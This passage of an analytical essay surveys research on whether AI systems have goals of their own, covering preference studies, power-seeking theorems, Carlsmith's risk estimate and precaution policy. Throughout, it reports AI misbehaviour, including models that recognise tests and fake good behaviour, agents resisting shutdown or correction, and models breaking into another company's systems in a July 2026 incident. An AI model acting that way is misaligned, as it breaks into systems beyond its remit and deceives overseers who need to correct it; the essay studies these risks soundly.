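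This test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure, and most of the preferences did rise overall. But a model can also pass by giving the same answer at every step, and the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, had unusually flat results. Imperfect consistency also doesn't rule out lasting goals, since humans have such goals without being perfectly consistent.

A more direct question is whether the models will act to get what they rank highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. That outcome was sometimes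 near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared the entries.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

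Promising a model an outcome it ranked highly, even saving 1,000 lives, did not detectably improve its work compared with offering nothing. A plain instruction to try harder did improve the work, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices are not evidence that its preferences motivate it in other settings.

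This is a serious problem for reading *Utility Engineering* as evidence that models have their own goals, but it isn't decisive. The models may not have treated the sponsor as real. A model trained to write well for everyone may also have no habit of saving effort for better offers. The drop in quality for harmful outcomes shows that promised consequences can affect the work, though training to avoid assisting with harm would also explain the drop. The researchers did not test the most advanced models. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and co-authors in which preferences did predict the advice models gave about donations and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

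The preferences attributed to a model also depend on how they are measured. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between options with uncertain outcomes. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that choices also change with the order of the options, the persona a model adopts and the way the task is presented. If reordering the options makes a preference disappear, the system does not carry that preference across tasks and instructions.

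### Whether errors point in one direction

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask what kind of failure to expect from advanced AI. They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time, so its average squared error is 9, and all of it is bias. A second model answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average squared error is also 9, but its answers average 10, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

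The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, repeating each at least 30 times. The share of variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which one would not expect from a system with a settled wish to stay on.

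The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks learned the right target more quickly than they learned to move towards it reliably. Averaging many answers reduces variance, but an agent can rarely do this in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

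Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This counts against the own-goal sense for the models they tested, but their measure is limited evidence about goals. It compares answers with the right answer to a set question, so it would miss a preference that these questions don't bring out. Systematic error also needn't come from a goal, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it. And a system can vary its methods while keeping the same goal, like a burglar who tries a different window each night.

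The researchers caution that their tasks had clear and correct targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system will pursue it more accurately, and the researchers worry that systematic error would then dominate. The July incident fits systematic error better than random accident, because the models took a long series of actions towards one result that their developers had not wanted them to reach in that way.

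### Whether the answer depends on the observer

All these studies assume that there is a fact about whether a system is goal-directed. Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that there is no such fact independent of an observer. On this view, we can only ask how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires fits a system. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective.

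When a mouse in a maze heads for the cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or food now and not tomorrow. Each description fits the same run through the maze, and an observer can always add another detail. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering. Adding a second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other to tell which. The calculations soon become too large to carry out.

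*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether a system is an agent depends on where an observer draws the boundary between it and its surroundings, and on which causes the observer counts as the system's own. Several choices are usually reasonable, and a system can be an agent under one but not another. For example, whether a language model is an agent may depend on whether the observer counts its scaffold as part of the system.

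These arguments are right that we can't determine from a single number whether a system "is" an agent, but they do less to undermine specific predictions about what it will do. Someone who wants to know whether the mouse is after cheese or any food can put bread in the maze. Once an observer has said whether the scaffold counts as part of the system, it is a matter of fact whether the system stops when its user cancels the job, or takes resources that the job doesn't need. The difficulty about detail remains, because researchers can test only so many variations, and a goal that fits every test may still differ from the intended one in an untested situation.

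## Choosing a default when the evidence does not settle the matter

Tests on existing models do not rule out that a system has goals nobody gave it. Companies and governments still have to decide what the system may do and how closely to watch it. People often advise them to "assume agency", which can mean two different things.

Assuming agency by default can mean believing that the system has goals of its own. It can also mean treating the system as if it does, regardless of what anyone believes, because the opposite mistake would do more harm. Firearms instructors tell their pupils to treat every gun as loaded, and finding an empty one doesn't refute the rule. SJ Beard, who has written about the concept of agency in AI safety, gives a similar example from the Manhattan Project. Without claiming that uranium had goals, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers to treat enriched uranium like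 a mule that was trying to kick them, because otherwise they grew careless.

### A rule for cheap precautions

Let *p* be the probability that a system has goals of its own, *L* the loss that a precaution would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Treating the system as an agent pays when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

In a toy example with invented numbers, a person must approve every payment the system makes. This precaution costs 1 unit, the avoidable loss is 100 units, and the chance that the system has goals of its own is 5 per cent.

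| | System has its own goals (5%) | System has none (95%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skip it | 100 | 0 | 5 |

The precaution is worth taking even though the system is probably harmless. The break-even probability is *C*/*L*, or 1 per cent, so someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent should both take it. They would disagree about a precaution that costs 10, because its break-even probability is 10 per cent. The more a precaution costs, the stronger the case its supporters need to make for the agency premise.

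*L* includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the system could easily bypass the approval step, *L* is close to zero, however bad the catastrophe would be.

### How the rule can justify too much

In arguments about human extinction, *L* is enormous. If the avoidable loss is 10 million units, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify a precaution that costs 1. Hardly anyone can show that an imagined disaster is less likely than that, so the rule would support almost any cheap precaution. A thousand such precautions would cost 1,000 units, and the money might do far more good elsewhere.

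Precautions can also cause harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Governments could try to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, which might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power. Many services would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. In the toy example, suppose the precaution has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 400 units. That adds 8 units to its expected loss, enough to make the precaution no longer worth taking.

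Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers shouldn't make such calculations about AI catastrophe. A car insurer can base a probability on past accidents, and a poker player can work one out from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster puts *p* at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the expected loss in the toy example is 0.1 or 10, and the rule leads to opposite choices.

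This is a good reason not to base burdensome policies on the rule. It is a weaker objection to light precautions, whose break-even probability may be below nearly everyone's estimate. A company that refuses to estimate *p* still has to choose, and if it skips the approval step, it acts as if *p* were under 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Where such a policy exists, choosing it doesn't require a probability estimate.

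### How a default can turn into evidence

Suppose a company puts the chance at 5 per cent, adopts the approval step and writes in its safety plan, "We treat this model as an agent with its own goals." A year later, a ministry cites the plan as proof that even the developers regard the model as such an agent. The ministry now uses a probability of 100 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. This raises the expected loss to 100 units, so a precaution that costs 50 units seems worthwhile. The company could have prevented this by writing the 5 per cent next to the default.

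The default can also affect how people interpret behaviour. If a model keeps working after its user cancels a job, a tester who treats it as an agent may record that it resisted, when it may only have misread the message.

Beard also points out that, unlike with uranium, the way people describe AI could affect how it behaves. Texts that describe AI systems as pursuing goals can end up in their training data, and developers who expect such systems may choose training methods that produce them. Assuming by default that AI systems will pursue goals could therefore make it more likely that they do. Beard presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

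### Reasons to treat systems as agents

One argument for the default rests on how well it predicts behaviour, rather than on the consequences of choosing wrongly. To take Dennett's "intentional stance" toward something is to predict what it will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires that guide its actions. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay about what agents might look like in a world with advanced AI, gives cats and countries as examples. If a country's neighbours cut off its gas, we can predict that it will look for other suppliers without knowing which official will make the calls. On Dennett's view, we are right to describe the country this way if doing so predicts its behaviour best.

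Describing a thermostat in terms of aims adds nothing, because we can already predict its behaviour from the manual. No such manual exists for a large language model, because its developers chose the training process rather than each behaviour. Describing the model in terms of aims may therefore be the best available way to predict what it will do in a new situation.

Predictive success supports treating many current systems as agents in the task sense. It gives much less support to the own-goal sense, because a system with a lasting goal and one without may behave identically until somebody cancels the job. If nobody has tested that case, predictive success can't show which kind of system it is, and any reason to assume a lasting goal has to come from the consequences of being wrong.

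One wrong default may do much more harm than the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. People can remove an unnecessary approval step later, but they may not be able to undo a loss of control. Preparation may also take a long time, so waiting for clear evidence could leave too little time to prepare.

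Good test results may not be enough to justify dropping a precaution, because models can now often tell when they are being tested. Suppose a system without goals of its own always passes a certain test, while a system that has them recognises the test and passes 80 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system has its own goals falls from 5 per cent only to 4:

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.04

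The approval step is still worthwhile. If a system with its own goals passed the test only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would lower the probability that the system has such goals to about 0.5 per cent, and the company could drop the step. So the default should depend on how good the tests are as well as on their results.

Many inexpensive precautions make sense without the agency premise. A person who approves payments may catch a thief with a stolen password, or a model that has misread an invoice. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such defences outside the model because they work against misuse as well as against systems that act against their makers' intentions. The default matters most for precautions that would be pointless if the system had no goals of its own, such as checking whether it protects a hidden aim by behaving differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

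### Reasons against the default

People's main example of an agent is a human being. *Decomposing Agency* observes that a natural way to imagine advanced AI is to picture a very clever person and then adjust the picture. Anyone who does this may forget to remove ambition, resentment or the wish to stay alive, and so expect a machine to have them without any evidence from the machine itself.

Treating a model like a person can also lead to bad security, because it encourages people to rely on the model to judge whether a request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an attacker who uses a model to write emails that trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The attacker asks for a persuasive email, as an honest marketing department might. The harmful purpose appears only in the attacker's own software, which combines the email with stolen personal details. To judge the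 request, the model would need a lot of private information about its user, and collecting it would create new risks. Filters that detect suspicious emails work better, and using them doesn't require deciding whether the model is an agent.

A focus on agents can also draw attention away from other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about people and organisations that use AI for their own ends, and about harms such as mass surveillance, job losses and greater inequality. Central control of AI would make some of these problems worse. Making powerful models widely available helps defenders but could release a system that nobody can control. Compromise doesn't remove this conflict, so a government that adopts the default has to consider what it gives up.

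In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they ask for stronger reasons when a policy restricts people before any harm has occurred, especially if less restrictive options exist. They also ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, since otherwise their demands are likely to grow with each new model. The essay is mainly about misuse, but the request is just as reasonable when the feared harm comes from an AI's own goals. The essay uses encryption to show that restrictions can do serious harm that is easy to overlook. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it, but it later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

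### Risks that may turn out to be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. A forecast of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more observation won't reveal how future leaders will behave.

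Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubt resembles Garfinkel's point about the cleaning robot. Makers would redesign a system that misread simple instructions long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a more sophisticated system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. The argument from early failures is convincing for systems that take instructions too literally, but much weaker for a system that can recognise tests. For that kind of system, the argument depends on how quickly detection methods improve.

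In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, objects to labelling a risk "speculative" and then giving it lower priority. The label alone doesn't justify the lower priority. Astronomers paid attention to the asteroid YR4 even though it might miss Earth. In the toy example, a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 5, whether the uncertainty is about an existing fact or the future.

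The distinction does matter when people can pay to find out. In the toy example, a perfect test would let the company take the precaution only when needed, reducing the expected cost from 1 unit to 0.05, so the company should pay up to 0.95 units for the test. If the precaution cost 10 units, the company would do better to skip it, with an expected loss of 5. A perfect test would reduce that to 0.5, so it would be worth up to 4.5 units. Evidence about agency is therefore worth more when precautions are expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research on risks and require companies to report failures, and someone who takes the agency premise much more seriously than they do has good reason to support both policies.

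### Amodei's middle position

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the view that AI systems can't become dangerous because developers train them to follow instructions. He argues that the results of training are too unpredictable to rule out danger. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power.

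According to Amodei, the usual argument for that claim is that, because of instrumental convergence, a model that learns to achieve many different goals in training also learns to seek power, and then does so in the real world. He thinks people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that. Much like Byrnes, Amodei thinks later training mostly selects among the humanlike motivations and characters that models pick up from text. Training can also teach a model how to do its work, so it doesn't have to derive every method from the goal.

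Critics replied that Amodei was generalising from weak systems. They argued that a system that doesn't seek power will lose to one that does, so somebody will eventually build the more dangerous kind. A defender of Amodei answered that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise the chance of finishing its software, and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the chance that the code exists. The critics' point about competition is serious, but it is a forecast about what people will build and doesn't show that every capable system must seek power.

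Amodei is still worried because models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat all other players. It might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. Amodei thinks such behaviour is plausible enough to prepare for, though he doesn't claim it is probable. So he rejects the general belief in power-seeking agents but still favours precaution.

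His account also affects which precautions make sense. A monitor that checks only for attempts to gain money or computing power might miss the model that acts as if it is in a game until after it has done harm. Research that assumes a single-minded maximiser could therefore protect people against the wrong system and draw effort away from the bounded AI services that Drexler proposed.

### Whether agency is one thing

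Beard's more basic objection is that agency isn't a "natural kind", meaning a category that reflects how the world is and not just what people find useful. Gold is a standard example, since all gold has the same atomic number, whereas weeds are just plants that somebody doesn't want. Beard thinks agency is more like weeds. It conveniently summarizes several facts about how a system makes decisions, and the summary describes people well but may mislead us about machines.

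A system could get better at modelling itself, processing information and keeping itself separate from its surroundings without becoming more like a maximiser of one utility function. Beard warns that people overlook this when they take the ideal agent of economic theory to be the real thing and treat every actual agent as an imperfect copy, because they then expect AI systems to become more like the ideal as they improve.

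Several readers thought this argument proved too little. They objected that biologists work well with concepts without sharp boundaries, such as species, and that one can describe a system as pursuing goals without supposing that it maximises a utility function. Beard agreed with much of this and doesn't think the argument shows that AI is safe. The argument does show that "Is it an agent?" is a poor question for a risk assessment. An assessor learns more by testing for specific kinds of behaviour separately, because a system may show one without the others.

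### What official risk assessments do

Official documents mostly take this approach. Bengio, who also proposed the Scientist AI, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control:

- The system has capabilities that could undermine human control.
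- It has a propensity to use them in harmful ways.
- People deploy it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm.

The first condition includes "agentic capabilities", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues define as the capacity to act autonomously, carry out plans, use tools and achieve short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles. This is agency in the task sense, and they say that having the relevant capabilities isn't sufficient for loss of control. The second condition would cover the system's own goals, but also a malicious person's instructions to escape control. The third covers factors such as whether the system can move money or has access to a power grid.

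This separation is useful because the answers change at different speeds. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that AI agents couldn't yet work alone for as long as loss of control would require, but also reported that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An assessor may have to revise the answer about capability several times a year, but those revisions aren't evidence about what a system tends to do with its abilities.

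The chapter's summary is worded less carefully than its main text. It describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with people's intentions, while the main text defines misalignment as a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with those intentions. A chatbot that once threatened a user counts as misaligned under the main text's definition, though nobody has shown that it had a lasting goal. Someone who read only the summary could believe that researchers had found such a goal.

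The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also treats these matters as properties to assess. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its safety chapter requires companies always to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies must also consider a model's propensities and affordances, as well as its capabilities.

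*The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives examples from the code's appendix. The appendix lists the ability to evade human oversight as a capability, and misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness", unreliability and discriminatory bias as propensities. The code therefore requires a precaution without assuming that models tend to escape human control. Every company that follows it has to examine the risk of losing control, but may conclude that its model has no such tendency.

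*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue written to inform technical standards, takes a similar approach. Its chapter "Agency" covers goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-copying and persuasion. The catalogue distinguishes agency, which involves pursuing an objective by acting on the environment, from autonomy, which is freedom to act without full human supervision. In one example, a scheduling assistant's user always met people in restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic. When the user asks for an online meeting, the assistant argues that the restaurant is safe, because it has learned the goal "book restaurants" instead of "book what the user prefers". The catalogue is meant as a checklist of problems to look for, so listing a problem does not mean it has been found.

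When tests are inconclusive, a checklist doesn't settle whether to act or wait. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench useless or harmful policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. A company could record that its tests found no lasting goals, estimate a 5 per cent chance that the model has them anyway, and require approval for payments until a better test is available. To justify a precaution that cost ten times as much, it would need better evidence that the model has goals of its own.

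## How the conclusion changes with the assumption

Better evidence about agency is most useful if it could greatly change the estimate of risk. Carlsmith's report can be used to check whether it could, because it divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's probabilities date from April 2021 and cover the years up to 2070. They apply to what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

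| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
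| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so the chance that all six hold is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The six factors in Carlsmith's report give about 5 per cent. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, for instance if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, though the report's factors still give the earlier figure.

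He warned readers not to rely on the estimate. It ranged from about 1 per cent with his lowest plausible guesses for the premises to about 40 per cent with his highest, and his own best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The number of premises can also distort the result. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent will get at most 53 per cent from an argument with six premises and 28 per cent from one with twelve, even if every premise is practically certain. The calculation is now more useful for seeing which disagreements matter than as a forecast.

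### Changing the factors

The agency premise enters through the first two factors. The first mixes agency with capability, so someone could choose a low number because they expect slow progress, even if they have no doubts about agency. The second is closer to the premise. Carlsmith gave it a 20 per cent chance of being false, mainly because planning with a broad model of the world might not be very useful for most tasks, and specialised systems might do them instead.

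The first row of the next table uses only Carlsmith's own numbers. The other four rows are illustrations that keep his last three factors, which multiply to 0.247.

| Case | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5.1% |
| People are certain to be able to build APS systems and to have strong incentives | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 9.9% |
| Incentives are probably weak | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.3% |
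| As in the second row, but the systems' goals end with each task | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| As in the second row, but the systems' goals last across tasks | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 19.8% |

Complete certainty about the first two premises doesn't quite double the estimate. Scepticism can change it more, since doubt about incentives can bring it close to zero. But companies now sell general agents to the public, so a factor of 0.20 for incentives would be hard to defend in late 2026.

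The 1.3 per cent is also too low on Carlsmith's own assumptions, because the six-premise version ignores every catastrophe in a world without strong incentives. His appendix has a shorter version that leaves incentives out and puts the alignment factor at 0.35:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

If the alignment factor is 0.40 with strong incentives and 0.35 overall, it must be 0.15 without them, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. Cutting the chance of strong incentives from 0.80 to 0.20 then lowers the alignment factor to 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20, and the total risk becomes 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 2.6 per cent. This change roughly halves the risk in the shorter version, but reduces it to a quarter in the longer one.

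The last two rows of the table differ only in the kind of agent people build, yet one result is eight times the other. Carlsmith's definition allows both kinds, and the difference appears in his third factor. He says that whether a system will seek power depends partly on the time horizon of its objectives. He also notes that a system has a reason to fake good behaviour before deployment only if it looks far enough ahead to care about what happens afterwards. An agent whose goal ends when it has bought a plane ticket, for example, has no reason to do this.

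The 0.10 is above zero because an agent in the task sense can still do great harm if its task is large enough. Later factors would probably fall too. Carlsmith gives short time horizons as one reason the damage might stay below a trillion dollars. If the fourth factor dropped from 0.65 to 0.30 as well, the result would be 1.1 per cent. Someone can therefore be certain of the agency premise as Carlsmith words it and still reach a much lower estimate than his.

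### From having goals to seeking power

Even an AI with lasting goals won't necessarily come into conflict with humanity. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This may do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to gain anything. It would become far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Training might teach the system never to consider such plans, but Carlsmith suspects this would be hard if the system understands how useful they would be.

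There is some evidence that systems find resources useful without being instructed to collect them. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock blocks in place as barricades and to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. The simulated world was very simple, though, and nobody had tried to discourage this behaviour.

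People often object that most humans aren't very interested in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, an AI's behaviour while power is hard to get is weak evidence of what it will do once power is easy to get.

The claim that power "promotes" a goal is also somewhat vague. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. The choice of account could matter. For example, buying a lottery ticket raises the probability of becoming rich, but that doesn't show that everyone who wants to be rich will buy one.

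### The theorem about most reward functions

The best-known attempt to prove instrumental convergence is *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and co-authors, who include Shah. It describes an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is roughly the reward that the agent can expect to collect from there if it behaves as well as possible:

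Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward in *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting there. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because power concerns only the future. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

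A small example shows how goals are counted in the proof. Suppose an agent can either shut down for ever or enter a room with two states, *a* and *b*, and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in the two where it gets the 3, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 100 states and every outcome had a different reward, shutting down would be best in one of every 101 assignments.

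The general theorem says that if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, then across reshufflings of the rewards, the first state has more power than the second at least as often as it has less. Turner and co-authors infer that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

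One of Thorstad's objections is that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish that agents will try to disempower humanity. In this model, having more power just means being better placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

Another objection is that the counting argument can be made to give the opposite result. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If the room has 100 states and Dreamland has 900, then 90 per cent of the possible orders of rewards favour Dreamland. If agents would behave like this, engineers have an easy way to make them retire. If an intelligent agent would instead see that 900 ways of counting sheep are hardly better than one, then the number of states is a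 poor guide to its behaviour, including when the count favours avoiding shutdown.

The third objection is the most important for a forecast. An agent acts on the goals it has, and the theorem describes what would happen if those goals were shuffled. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of bad arrangements without making Thorstad any more likely to have one of them. The theorem supports a prediction about a particular AI only if the AI's actual goals are typical of the shuffled ones, and the theorem's model includes no training process that could show whether they are.

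To suggest that they aren't typical, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies and rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours. This shows that a modern system doesn't need its makers to spell out every moral rule, but it is weaker evidence of how such a system would act. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 could presumably also have explained why breaking into another company is wrong.

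### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants defenders of the standard argument that a superintelligent system has desires at all and that those desires are a random draw from all possible desires, though both assumptions could be disputed. Gallow then asks which choices such an agent would be likely to make.

If an agent has only two options, such as taking over a power station or leaving it alone, neither is more likely, because as many desires favour one as the other. Gallow allows the agent to care about what it does as well as what results, so an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi may not want to stop to seize resources. Turner and co-authors leave such desires out of their model. The disagreement is partly the long-standing one about whether preferences concern states of the world or whole histories.

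Gallow does find three ways in which even random desires favour some choices over others.

The first is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to only one outcome, its value to a random agent is one random draw. If it leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, its value is the average of two draws, which has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √2. Among several acts, the one whose value varies most is the most likely to rank best, and also the most likely to rank worst. In one of Gallow's examples, this makes the chances of choosing three acts about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

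The second is a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes require the agent to keep its desires. If its values for the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best outcome is one of those two with probability 2/3.

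The third is a bias towards having more choices later. If a different prize is offered each day for five days, and taking one ends the game, an agent with random preferences will like the first prize best only one time in five, so it will usually wait.

None of this amounts to a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it and offers the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Getting rid of humanity might also leave an agent with fewer choices, since people constantly give it decisions to make.

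Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. The biases make some acts more likely than others, but those acts may still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

This is a fair answer to the word "default", but it is less reassuring about whether developers could correct an AI's goals after building it. Of the biases, the one towards keeping one's desires matters most for that, and odds of two to one against cooperation would be a serious problem. Gallow accepts that such an agent may not let people shut it down to change its desires.

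### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he thinks the idea of instrumental convergence contains an important truth and tries to state it exactly. He measures power by the range of results, certain or risky, that an agent could bring about. An expected utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there.

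Real choices are seldom like that, because nearly every option rules out something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. His proof uses a choice like the following one between two positions, with ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, with the other nine at 1/12 each.

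| Agent | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, because it mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses B. We can't rank the two positions by power in a way that predicts the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

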